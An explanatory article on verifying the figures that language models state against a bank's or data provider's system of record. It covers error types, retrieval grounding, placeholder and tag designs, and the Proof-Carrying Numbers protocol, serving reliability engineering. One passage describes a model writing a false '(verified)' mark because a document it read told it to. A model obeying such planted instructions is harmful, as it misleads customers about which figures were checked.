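# Checking the figures a language model states against database records before release

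## What it means to check a figure against a system of record

Many companies now use language models to answer customers' questions about figures such as flight prices, account balances and invoice due dates. The company usually already has the correct figure in a system of record, a database that its staff and other software rely on. Checking a figure against the system of record means comparing what the model wrote with what that database holds, before the customer sees the answer.

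A system of record is the database that an organisation treats as the authoritative source for a given kind of fact. Most organisations have more than one. A bank may treat one system as authoritative for balances and another for customers' addresses. A spreadsheet of balances in the marketing department is a copy, even if it is accurate, because the organisation has not chosen it as the authoritative source.

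Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant about their account, and the assistant writes: "Your available balance is about $1,200, your $84.50 payment is due on 3 March, and you spent 15% less than in January." The bank's records show an available balance of $1,249.17 and a ledger balance of $1,431.02. The ledger balance counts every transaction the bank has posted to the account. The available balance is what the customer can spend now, and it is $181.85 lower because the bank is holding that amount for card purchases it has not yet posted. The records also show a payment of $84.50 due on 3 March, and spending of $718.00 in January and $612.40 in February.

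The assistant's sentence contains four numeric claims. A numeric claim is a figure in a model's answer together with the answer's description of what the figure measures, for whom or what, in which unit and at what time. Anyone checking "$1,200" needs the full claim, such as "This customer's available balance is currently about 1,200 US dollars."

The check compares each claim with a reference value from the system of record. The payment and its date are easy to check because the records hold exactly $84.50 and 3 March. The reference value for the balance is $1,249.17, so "about $1,200" is a fair description if the bank accepts rounding to the nearest hundred dollars. The 15% is a derived figure, which somebody has to compute from several records because no record holds it. Spending fell by $105.60, or 14.7% of January's $718.00, which rounds to 15%. The assistant got everything right, but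 the customer could not have detected a mistake.

### How a language model produces a number

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces numbers the same way. Depending on the model, $1,249.17 may be five or six tokens, each chosen in turn. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) surveys the research on this and concludes that models process numbers as pieces of language rather than as mathematical values, which would explain why some models have placed 9.11 above 9.9. Much of Ni's evidence comes from tests from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved quickly since, but they still generate numbers token by token.

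The source of the digits matters to a bank. If the software around the model has fetched the customer's record and placed it in the text the model reads (retrieval grounding), the model can copy the correct digits, which prevents many errors but not all. If the record is absent, the model can still complete the sentence "Your available balance is" with a number.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

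"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Neither a person nor a model can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about them. By the paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof treats writing true statements as harder than telling true statements from false ones. A model that can't reliably tell them apart for some kind of fact will also write false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors. For any birthday, there are 364 false dates and one true one. A bank balance is a more extreme case, because this morning's balance appeared nowhere in the training text, and between $0.00 and $2,000.00 there are 200,000 wrong amounts and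 one right one.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does too little to encourage models to answer "I don't know", because most of the tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. The scoring also favors specific guesses, since a model can earn the point with "September 30" but not with "sometime in autumn".

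This partly explains why a wrong figure reads like a right one. The same process wrote both, in equally confident wording. Wrong digits are also harder to spot than misspelled words. A reader notices "Wendesday" at once, but $1,294.17 looks as plausible as $1,249.17, and only someone who knows the balance can see that two digits are swapped.

### Six kinds of error

Researchers have classified these errors in several ways. *Benford's Curse* (2025) notes that "numerical hallucination" has no agreed definition, and lists miscounting, wrong reproduction, substitution and fabrication among its forms. *FRED* (2025), which covers financial answers, separates wrong quantities from wrong entities (such as a figure that belongs to another company), wrong relations between things, and statements that no source can confirm. When a database is available, it is more useful to classify errors by what happened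 between the record and the sentence, because that determines whether comparing the two will reveal the error. The bank's assistant could make six kinds of error.

| Error | What the assistant might write | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | "Your overdraft limit is $500." | The account has no overdraft, and no record holds a limit. |
| Miscopied figure | "Your available balance is $1,294.17." | Two digits of $1,249.17 changed places. |
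| Right figure for the wrong thing or date | "Your available balance is $1,431.02." | That is the ledger balance. |
| Wrong arithmetic | "You spent 17% less than in January." | The model divided the $105.60 fall by February's spending instead of January's. |
| Wrong unit or scale | "Your $8,450 payment is due on 3 March." | The database stores the amount in cents, as 8450. |
| Outdated figure | "Your available balance is $1,449.17." | That was the balance before a $200 purchase this morning. |

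A miscopied figure is the easiest error to catch. The check looks up the available balance, finds $1,249.17 and rejects $1,294.17. Ni notes that systems for summarising company accounts have produced material misstatements by miscopying entries or adding them up wrongly. An error of unit or scale is nearly as easy to catch if the check has the unit for both figures. A program that compared only the digits, 8450 with 8450, would let the $8,450 payment through.

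When a model invents a figure and the database holds the real value, the two will almost certainly differ and the comparison will fail. If the database holds no value, as with the overdraft limit, there is nothing to compare and the claim is unverifiable. This is common with prices. BeSeenByAI, a firm that sells services to make websites visible to AI systems, took 136 websites that displayed no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what each brand cost, with web search switched on. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), 78.5% of the responses stated a price anyway. An unverifiable claim may still be true, and some of these prices may have been genuine, since about a third of the answers did not cite the brand's own site and may have drawn on review or comparison sites.

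A correct figure attached to the wrong thing is harder to catch. A check that only searched the customer's records for "1,431.02" would find it, and would pass a sentence that overstates what the customer can spend by $181.85. To catch the error, the check must first establish that the sentence is about the available balance, and then compare the figure with that record only. BeSeenByAI's study suggests that such mix-ups are common. The firm examined 38 cases by hand in which the assistants seemed to disagree about a price. Ten involved a wrong number for the right company. In seventeen, the assistants had quoted different plans or billing periods, and in six, a different business with the same name. Four of the remaining cases were effectively the same figure, and one was the researchers' own mistake. Mix-ups about what a price belonged to therefore outnumbered wrong numbers by 23 to 10,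 though this was a single run on a small sample.

A simple lookup can't catch wrong arithmetic, because no record contains the correct percentage. The check has to calculate it from the underlying records. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding two numbers and found that all of them did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Most of the time, the models either misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a carry in a borderline case, where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors looked largely independent of one another, so if a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* of them in a sum right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and twenty borderline carries, that is about 82%. Amounts like $718.00 and $612.40 are too short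 to involve many carries, so in a bank's answer, dividing by the wrong month's figure is probably the greater risk.

Whether a comparison catches an outdated figure depends on how old the reference value is. If the check uses the live balance, $1,449.17 fails. If the check and the model both use last night's copy of the accounts, the figure passes and the customer receives a balance that is $200 too high.

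### How often chatbots get prices and financial answers wrong

Two studies from September 2026 give some idea of the scale of the problem, though both come from firms with something to sell. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, put 220 shopping questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each question five times per service and collected 8,794 responses. Product.ai published the results itself, and The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) gives the main numbers. Of 913 answers containing a price that the researchers could verify, 85% matched the current listed price. The other 137 or so had a median error of $300. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, quotes the researchers as saying that almost no answers fell between exactly right and badly wrong.

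If that pattern holds elsewhere, errors should be easier to catch, since a price that is $300 off will fail even a comparison with a wide tolerance. In the study, 86% of questions produced a repeatable factual conflict somewhere among their answers. Cawley's headline misreads this as the assistants being wrong 86% of the time. Each question drew about forty answers, so a few bad ones could place a question in the 86% even if the rest were correct.

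The other study, Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings and found mistakes 57% of the time. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots for customers. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that Saturn ran each question five times, assessed more than 10,000 responses, and left one retired model out of the headline average. Accuracy was 54% on the easiest questions, which required no calculation, and 12% on hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Some models failed 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Randall also reports Saturn's observation that the wrong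 answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as the correct ones.

The 57% includes more than wrong figures, because Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, 37.1% were incomplete in some other way, 6.1% contained fabricated rules and 2.3% gave out-of-date guidance. More than half were therefore omissions, which comparison with a database cannot catch, because a deadline that the model never mentioned leaves no figure to look up. Both studies tested general chatbots rather than assistants with access to one firm's records, so their rates do not apply to the bank.

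### What a match proves

A failed comparison does not always mean a wrong answer. AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) compared every amount in ChatGPT's answers about the cost of 20 business tools with the vendors' pricing pages as they stood on the morning of 1 December 2026. Of the 17 answers that could be assessed, eight gave only amounts that were on the page, eight gave at least one amount that was not, and one matched only in a different currency. The marketplace does not call the missing amounts errors, since a price can come from a help article, from another region's price list or from dividing an annual fee by twelve. The sample is tiny, but a mismatch with a database can also mean that the figure was checked against the wrong source.

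A figure can match the database and still be wrong, because the database can be wrong. Suppose a customer's loan agreement sets the payment at $94.50, but a clerk entered $84.50 in the database. The assistant states $84.50, the check passes it, and the customer pays $10 too little. Comparing the answer with the record can't reveal this error, because the record itself is wrong. Someone has to find it by going back to the loan agreement. The check does at least ensure that the assistant gives the same figure as the bank's statements and staff, and once someone corrects the record, the assistant's next answer has to match the correction.

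## What retrieval grounding fixes and which errors it leaves

Retrieval grounding, which researchers usually call retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model the customer's records before it writes. A separate check is useful only if some answers still don't match the database.

When a customer asks "How much can I spend?", the bank's software goes through roughly five steps:

1. It identifies the customer from the login and works out which records the question calls for.
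2. It sends a request to the database, either a lookup that a programmer wrote in advance or a query that a model writes on the spot.
3. The database returns the records, in this case an available balance of $1,249.17 and a ledger balance of $1,431.02.
4. The software adds both figures and their labels to the text the model reads, along with the customer's question and an instruction to answer from the records.
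5. The model writes its answer.

In the last step, having $1,249.17 in the prompt makes the correct digits far more probable than any others, but the model can still write different digits or give the ledger balance instead of the available balance. The earlier steps can fail too. If the software requests the wrong account, or the database returns last night's balance, the model will give the customer a wrong figure even if it copies perfectly.

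### Google's DataGemma experiments

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues at Google (2024) tested grounding on statistics by connecting language models to Data Commons, a Google repository of more than 250 billion public data points from bodies such as the United Nations and national census offices. They wrote 101 test queries, of which 96 called for statistics and five, such as a request for a haiku, did not. They built their models, called DataGemma, from the open Gemma models and tried two designs.

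In one design, the software put tables in the prompt. A fine-tuned Gemma model turned the user's query into narrower questions, each about one statistic in one place. Data Commons returned tables for these questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, used them to write the final answer. The prompts were long, averaging 38,000 tokens in one set of queries, because comparing every country over several years takes many tables.

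Evaluators then compared each statistic in the answers with the tables. When the smaller of two Gemma models wrote the questions, 98.6% of 210 statistics matched and three were misquoted. When the larger model wrote them, 98.9% of 190 matched and two were misquoted. Without the tables, Gemini gave only 28 statistics across all 101 queries, and 39% of them were accurate.

Gemini's conclusions from the figures were much less reliable. Evaluators judged 71.9% of 82 inferences correct in the first run and 76.4% of 123 in the second. Some of the remaining inferences were wrong, such as a list of the top five countries that left one out. Others went beyond the data, such as one that inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. A check that only compared quoted statistics with the tables would miss both kinds of error.

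Only 24% of queries in the first run and 29% in the second produced an answer with statistics from Data Commons, so the 99% figure describes only the minority of cases in which retrieval succeeded. The other queries failed mostly because Data Commons lacked the data (38–43%) or the Gemma model generated incomplete or incorrect questions (31–40%). In 8–11% of the failures, Gemini received the tables but did not use them. A bank's coverage should be better, since its programmers know which fields its database holds.

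The other design is closer to a check, because the model writes its figure before the lookup. The team trained Gemma on about 400 examples to attach a question for Data Commons to each statistic it wrote. If the model wrote that California has 39 million people, it would attach "What is the population of California?" The software split that question into a statistic, a place and an operation such as ranking, and fetched a value.

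The looked-up value was right in 57.7% of 366 cases with the smaller model and 58.8% of 114 cases with the larger one. The model's own figure was right in 4.9% and 16.7% of those cases. Most wrong lookups happened because Data Commons returned a related statistic instead of the right one, which it often did not hold. In about 7% of cases, the model had attached an irrelevant question. Many other questions got no statistic back. The paper's text lists the share that got a response as 23–24%, but the counts in its tables give 46% (366 of 793 questions) and 28% (114 of 407).

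Radhakrishnan and colleagues displayed the model's figure and the looked-up figure side by side. Google's announcement, *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* (Chen and Ramaswami, 2024), instead describes software that automatically replaces the model's figure with the looked-up one. In the published results for the larger model, the lookup was right in 58.8% of cases, the model in 16.7%, and both in 9.7%. Overwriting would therefore correct the model's figure in 58.8 − 9.7 = 49.1% of cases and replace a correct figure with a wrong one in 16.7 − 9.7 = 7.0%.

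| Effect of overwriting the model's figure | Smaller model (366 figures) | Larger model (114 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure corrected | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Right figure spoiled | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Right before and after | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Wrong before and after | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Not accounted for | 7.1% | 7.0% |

The last row is there because the published categories do not sum to 100%. For both models, the gap equals the share of irrelevant questions, so the evaluators may have left those cases out, but the paper does not explain the gap.

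Overwriting would have corrected seven figures for each one it spoiled here, but only because the models were wrong so often. The larger model got 19 of its 114 figures right, and overwriting would have spoiled eight of those. Overwriting replaces the model's accuracy with the lookup's, so it helps only when the lookup is right more often than the model. If the model has the records in its prompt and quotes 99% of them correctly, overwriting its figures from a lookup that is right 59% of the time would make many correct figures wrong.

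The study was small, and Google ran it on its own system with models that are now long out of date, so the 5–17% accuracy rate should not be expected of current models. The failed lookups are a more lasting problem, because a better model does not add missing statistics to a database. The study also suggests that users' approval is weak evidence of accuracy. Independent raters preferred the smaller model's answers, with looked-up figures attached, to plain Gemma's in 62% of comparisons, although 95% of the figures the smaller model had written itself were wrong. The team suspected that raters liked answers with statistics in them.

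### When the record contradicts the model's training

A model that has the correct record in its prompt might still write a figure it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one that contained the answer. When a model's first answer was wrong and the document was right, the model kept its first answer in 4–7% of cases and gave an answer that matched neither in another 6–17%. With the documents, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 94.1% overall, and was lowest on drug doses, at 86.3%.

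Wu and colleagues also introduced errors into the documents. GPT-4o then replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. The models adopted small errors more often than large ones. In one example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 30 mg, but GPT-4o had answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 30 mg when given the correct document and 45 mg when the document listed 45 mg, but it went back to 20 mg when the document listed 300 mg. A model may therefore ignore an absurd database entry, but it will probably repeat a plausible error, such as an outdated balance or a typing mistake.

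Newer models follow the text in front of them even more closely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film, by putting a false statement before each question. GPT-5.5 followed the false statement 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. The rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1% when the model had given its answer earlier in the conversation. These were facts about names, so the rates may differ for figures. They are still a reason to fetch the record before the assistant first replies, because a guess in an earlier message may make the model less likely to follow the record.

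*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the bank's situation. Nine open models turned short database-style records into sentences, and some of the records contained deliberately false facts. Another model scored how faithful each sentence was to its record on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was nearly the same for true records (4.49) and false ones (4.44). Models did sometimes depart from a false record. For example, when a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year.

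A model should very rarely replace a customer's retrieved balance with a figure from training, because it has learned no competing figure for that balance. The risk is greater for public figures that change, such as tax thresholds and list prices, because last year's value may appear in thousands of training documents.

Telling a model to check retrieved records may not protect it from false ones. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested such an instruction with questions about news events. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted a false answer from a passage 43% of the time for events before its training ended and 92% of the time for later ones. When the model was told to assess the passage's reliability and either answer from it or decline, its adoption of false answers for the earlier events rose to 75%. Its accuracy with true passages for those events fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely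 because it declined to answer. The results were poor partly because the instruction also gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge. In a separate comparison on recent events, giving the passage priority without asking for a check also made models adopt more false answers.

Models can also report far too many errors. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) asked models whether sets of company accounts were internally consistent, using a prompt that listed relationships to check. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model reported errors in 95–100% of the accounts that had none. The best-calibrated model raised no false alarms, but it found only 79% of the planted errors when the accounts used realistic rounding. An ordinary program that compares $1,294.17 with $1,249.17 has neither problem, provided it has found the right record.

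### Copying and calculating from the right data

A model can make copying errors even when it has the right data and no conflicting figure from training. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted how often smaller open models misquoted or left out values from a table they were using. On one set of questions, the rate ranged from 5.7% of responses for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or misquote anything lowered its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. These rates overstate the danger to a user because they include errors anywhere in the model's working. Of Qwen3-8B's responses with such an error, 47% still ended in the right answer.

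A model can misstate a number even when the database has just supplied it. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about 8.6 million Chicago crime records, using gpt-oss-120b, a larger open OpenAI model. The assistant queries the database and then has the model put the result into plain English. For one question, the database returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer said 2,158,806. Rao and colleagues checked 849 answers in which the model had only to repeat a single whole number of at least 1,000. It did so exactly in only 399 of them, or 47%.

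In the earlier runs, only 17–21% of the answers had the exact number, but partway through the experiment the errors stopped, and all 289 remaining answers were right. Rao and colleagues had not changed their code. They suggest that the company hosting the model may have changed how it ran the model, but they could not confirm this. One model on one provider is little evidence of how common such faults are, but it does show that a grounded assistant can miscopy most of its figures for reasons its owner cannot see. Since this fault disappeared without notice, a similar one could presumably appear the same way.

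Calculation is a more persistent weakness. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, took sentences from the annual reports of large American companies, blanked out a figure in each, and asked models to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. Some blanks only required the model to look up one cell. Others required a change between periods, a calculation from two measures, or several steps. These are the results for three leading models of 2025 on the larger of two question sets:

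| Model | Look up one cell (1,606 figures) | Compare periods or categories (635) | Combine two measures (135) | Several steps (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30.0% |

Ten multi-step figures are too few to rank the models. The smaller, hand-labelled set adds eight. Of all 18, Gemini restored 15, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 six. Accuracy does drop for Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini was slightly better at two-measure calculations than at lookups, and most of its mistakes were in the units. Zhang and colleagues also kept only figures that all three models had judged answerable, so the hardest cases may be missing.

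In one multi-step example, the model had to work out what a fund had paid for a 90% interest in a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. A table gave the reporting company's 18.1% ownership and its $7.2 million share of the mortgage. Dividing 7.2 by 0.181 gives a total mortgage of about $39.7 million, which leaves $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of that is $20.2 million. Gemini got this right. GPT-4.1 and Claude multiplied correctly but ignored the mortgage, taking 90% of $62.1 million to get $55.9 million.

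Errors of scale were common in weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B often wrote the right digits with the wrong magnitude, such as $150 for $150 million. Zhang and colleagues estimated that fixing these errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that calculation is still a problem. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on business documents, lists wrong numerators and denominators among the common errors, much like the bank assistant that divided by February's spending. In another error it records, a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million when the filing stated $2,977 million. In *CIFQA* (2026), leading models answered between 45% and 84% of calculation-heavy financial questions correctly. The paper's own system, which used models only for language and planning and left the arithmetic to ordinary code, reached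 95.5%. The comparison may favor that system because the paper was testing its own design, but the other models' mistakes are plausible. They picked the wrong interest rate, compounded it wrongly, or mishandled dates.

### Fine-tuned models that add figures of their own

Some companies fine-tune a model, or train it further, on examples from their own field, which can make invented figures much more common. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) made two financial versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. The other also learned from 500 examples of financial questions and answers and 2,000 of financial calculation. All three models summarised the same 240 texts, half of which contained absolute amounts.

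The original model's summaries contained an apparently invented currency amount in 5.4% of cases. The rate was 82.5% for the version trained on financial writing and 90.8% for the version with extra training in calculation. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last figure, but its tables give 90.8%.) On texts without amounts, where any currency figure in the summary must be invented, the three rates were 0.8%, 96.7% and 90.0%.

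The fine-tuned models had learned what a financial summary usually includes and filled in those parts. One text contained only the fact that a company's data centre revenue had grown 142%. Both versions generated summaries with revenue of $1.3 billion, one with growth of 13% and the other with 11%. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first version's summaries, whatever the text was about.

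Putting real figures in the text did not solve the problem. On these texts, the rates were 69.2% for the first fine-tuned version and 91.7% for the second. The original model's rate was 11.7%, but Li and Liu found that their detector had flagged amounts the model had copied correctly from real company filings. The detector may therefore have overstated the fine-tuned models' rates on real filings too. False alarms cannot explain most of the difference, however, because on the synthetic texts the original model's rate was zero, while the fine-tuned versions' rates were 58.8% and 95.0%.

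The model was small and old, with a few thousand training examples, and a larger, more carefully trained model might not behave this way. Li and Liu's results are still a good reason to measure invented figures again after any fine-tuning, especially since the version trained to calculate produced the most.

### Which errors still justify a check

If a bank uses a strong current model and puts the right record in its prompt, the model should rarely invent balances or repeat figures from its training data. Checking is needed mainly for derived figures. Even with the right data in the prompt, models get totals, percentage changes and rankings wrong often enough that the bank should either calculate them in code before the model writes or recalculate them afterwards.

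Miscopied figures should be rare too, but an assistant that answers many questions will still produce some. Suppose a model misquotes 1.1% of its figures, the rate in the better of the two DataGemma runs with tables, and that the errors are independent. An answer with four figures then has a 1 − 0.989⁴, or about 4.3%, chance of containing at least one mistake. At 10,000 such answers a day, roughly 430 customers would receive a wrong figure. The best current models may well do better, but a program can compare a copied figure with its record in a fraction of a second, so the check is worth running even if the true number is a tenth as large. It would also catch a sudden fault like the one in the Chicago assistant.

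Better models will help least with retrieval errors. If the software fetches the wrong account or an old balance, a model that sticks more closely to its prompt will repeat the wrong figure more reliably. A check that compares the answer only with the text in the prompt will then pass it. To catch the error, the check has to determine independently which record the answer should match and fetch that record from the system of record.

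## Choosing where the check sits

Checking a figure requires identifying the database record to compare it with. The model can name the record as it writes, or separate software can work it out from the finished sentence. The three designs below differ mainly in how they identify the record.

With placeholders, the model writes the name of a database field where the figure should go, and software inserts the value. With tags, the model writes the figure itself but wraps it in a label that names a record, and software compares the figure with that record. With free-text checking, the model writes as it normally would, and a later step finds each figure, identifies what it refers to and looks up the value in the database. Here is how each would handle the bank customer's available balance.

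| | Placeholder | Tag | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes | Your available balance is `{{available_balance}}`. | Your available balance is `<claim id="b1">$1,249.17</claim>`. | Your available balance is $1,249.17. |
| Software | Replaces the field name with the field's value | Looks up record b1 and compares its value with $1,249.17 | Finds $1,249.17, works out that it describes the available balance, fetches that record and compares |
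| The customer sees | Your available balance is $1,249.17. | The same sentence, with a check mark beside the amount | The same sentence, if the figure passes |
| If the model would have swapped two digits | Nothing changes, because the model types no digits | A warning beside $1,294.17 | Whatever the bank does with a failed figure |

### Placeholders

Programmers have filled templates from databases since at least the 1980s. Someone writes "Your available balance is ___" once, and software fills in the blank for each customer. This prevents misquoted balances, but writing a template for every kind of answer takes a lot of work, and the results can sound robotic. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model write a new template for each answer, a method they call SymGen.

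The software gives the model the records as a list of field names and values. The prompt includes an instruction to write a field's name in double braces wherever its value belongs, and a small program then replaces each name with its value. The program can also record where each value came from, so a reader who hovers over a number can see its source.

Models were good at naming the right field when Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise basketball games from tables of statistics. The researchers judged by hand whether each placeholder fitted its sentence, and 99.8% and 99.5% did, respectively. When they instead added links afterwards by searching the finished text for each value in the table, only 35% and 46% of the links were right. Basketball statistics contain many small repeated numbers, so a 7 in the text might be any player's rebounds or assists. A search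 would do better on bank balances, which rarely match to the cent.

A placeholder fails if the model makes up a field name, because the program then has nothing to insert and prints "undefined". In the SymGen experiments, up to 4% of outputs contained at least one such error, depending on the model and prompt. Those models were from 2023 and newer ones probably do better, but a bank should still treat an answer with an unfilled placeholder as failed. The model can also ignore the instruction to use placeholders and type a number itself. Software can easily guard against this by rejecting any answer in which the model typed a digit, since the model has little reason to type one in this design.

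The bank assistant's original sentence shows two further difficulties. It gave the balance as "about $1,200", but a plain placeholder would produce "about $1,249.17", so the bank would need a second field or an instruction to round. It also said that spending had fallen 15%, a figure that no field contains. SymGen lets the model put a formula in the placeholder and leaves the arithmetic to software. On 200 school maths problems with very large numbers, this raised GPT-4's score from 64.0% to 75.0%, although having the model write a whole program raised it further, to 79.5%. Many of the remaining mistakes were plausible but wrong formulas. For example, if the model wrote a formula dividing $105.60 by $612.40, the bank's software would calculate it correctly but tell the customer that spending had fallen 17% rather than 15%.

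The more serious weakness is that the model can choose the wrong field. If it writes `{{ledger_balance}}` in a sentence about what the customer can spend, the software inserts $1,431.02, and there is no comparison that could catch the mistake.

Showing readers the source may not help much either. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to decide whether game summaries matched the statistics. The researchers made the incorrect summaries by replacing one placeholder with another whose value was within two units of the right one, which is this kind of error. People who could hover over the numbers to see their sources decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at spotting the errors.

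### Tags and Proof-Carrying Numbers

The fullest account of the tag design comes from the World Bank, which publishes economic statistics and wants chatbots to quote them correctly. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, sets out a protocol that works as follows:

1. The application fetches the relevant records and attaches an identifier to each.
2. The model receives the records, along with an instruction to enclose every number it takes from them in a tag containing the identifier.
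3. The application keeps its own copy of the records, taken directly from the database's response.
4. A program called the verifier finds each tag in the model's answer, looks up the identifier in that copy and compares the two values.
5. The application displays the answer with a label on each number.

Solatorio calls each entry in the application's copy a "claim". "Claim record" is a clearer name, since nobody will confuse it with a numeric claim. A claim record has seven fields:

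| Field | World Bank example | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0328 | b1 |
| What it measures | GDP growth | Available balance |
| For whom or what | Philippines | This customer's current account |
| Time | 2024 | 1 March, 09:14 |
| Reference value | 5.69201612823412 | 1249.17 |
| Unit | Percent | US dollars |
| Other details | Version of the dataset | Name of the database |

Each number gets one of three labels. A number is *verified* if it has a tag and agrees with the claim record, and the reader sees a badge beside it. It is *flagged* if it has a tag but the comparison fails, and the reader sees a warning. A number with no tag is *bare*. It appears as ordinary text, and readers are supposed to understand that nobody has checked it.

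The data provider or the application sets the rule for how closely the values must agree. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model's figure of 5.69% for Philippine growth triggered a warning because the rule required an exact match with a value that ran to 14 decimal places.

The verifier sits in the display software, so the model cannot add the verification badge itself. If the model writes "$1,294.17 (verified)", perhaps because a document it read contained an instruction to do so, the verifier does not treat those words as evidence. It looks only for tags, and the code in the paper removes any existing marks from inside a tag before adding its own. A customer could still mistake a check mark that the model typed after an untagged number for the real badge, so the badge should be something that ordinary text can't imitate.

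### What the guarantee covers

Solatorio proves several results about the protocol, and the two most important are that it is sound and that it is fail-closed. Soundness means that if the verifier labels a number *t* in the answer as verified, then the set of claim records *C* contains a record *c* that *t* matches under the matching rule Π, written *R*(*t*, *c*; Π) = 1. Fail-closed means that the verifier always labels a number as unverified if it has no tag, is tagged with a record that does not exist, or fails the comparison.

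Both follow from how the verifier works. Every number starts as unverified, and only a successful comparison can change that. Solatorio's proofs are a sentence or two long and rest on this fact. The results hold for any model, however bad, so the bank can change models without rewriting the check. But they assume that the software does what the design specifies. The World Bank's code repository, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes the protocol as "formally verified", but a proof about a design does not rule out a programming error such as a dropped minus sign.

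Soundness also guarantees only that a number with a badge matches the record it was tagged with, so the sentence around it can still be wrong. Suppose the model takes the Philippines' growth rate for 2023, tags it correctly with the 2023 record, and puts it in a sentence about 2024. The verifier finds that the number matches the 2023 record and displays a badge. The claim record contains the year, but the verifier never compares the year with the words around the number. Similarly, "You spent $718.00 in February" would get a badge if the model had tagged the amount with January's record.

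Tags catch some mix-ups that placeholders would let through. If the model writes the available balance, $1,249.17, but mistakenly tags it with the ledger record, the comparison fails. A placeholder with the same mistake would display the ledger balance, $1,431.02. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this helps. In that study, GPT-4.1-mini answered 96 financial questions twice, citing the table cell or passage behind each number. In 27 of the 192 attempts, the answer was right but the citations did not support it. A simple program that checked units and required each number to appear at its cited location rejected all 27 and accepted 151 of the 153 attempts with sound citations. Humans have not yet fully confirmed the labels behind these counts.

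The program worked because a wrongly cited cell usually holds a different number from the correct one. Xu and colleagues then constructed cases where the two numbers are the same. In one, a stock index was 191 in both 2010 and 2011, and they moved a citation for the 2010 value to the 2011 column. A check that only compares numbers would accept the wrong citation. A specialised verification model did only a little better, accepting four of six such swaps and rejecting two of six harmless ones.

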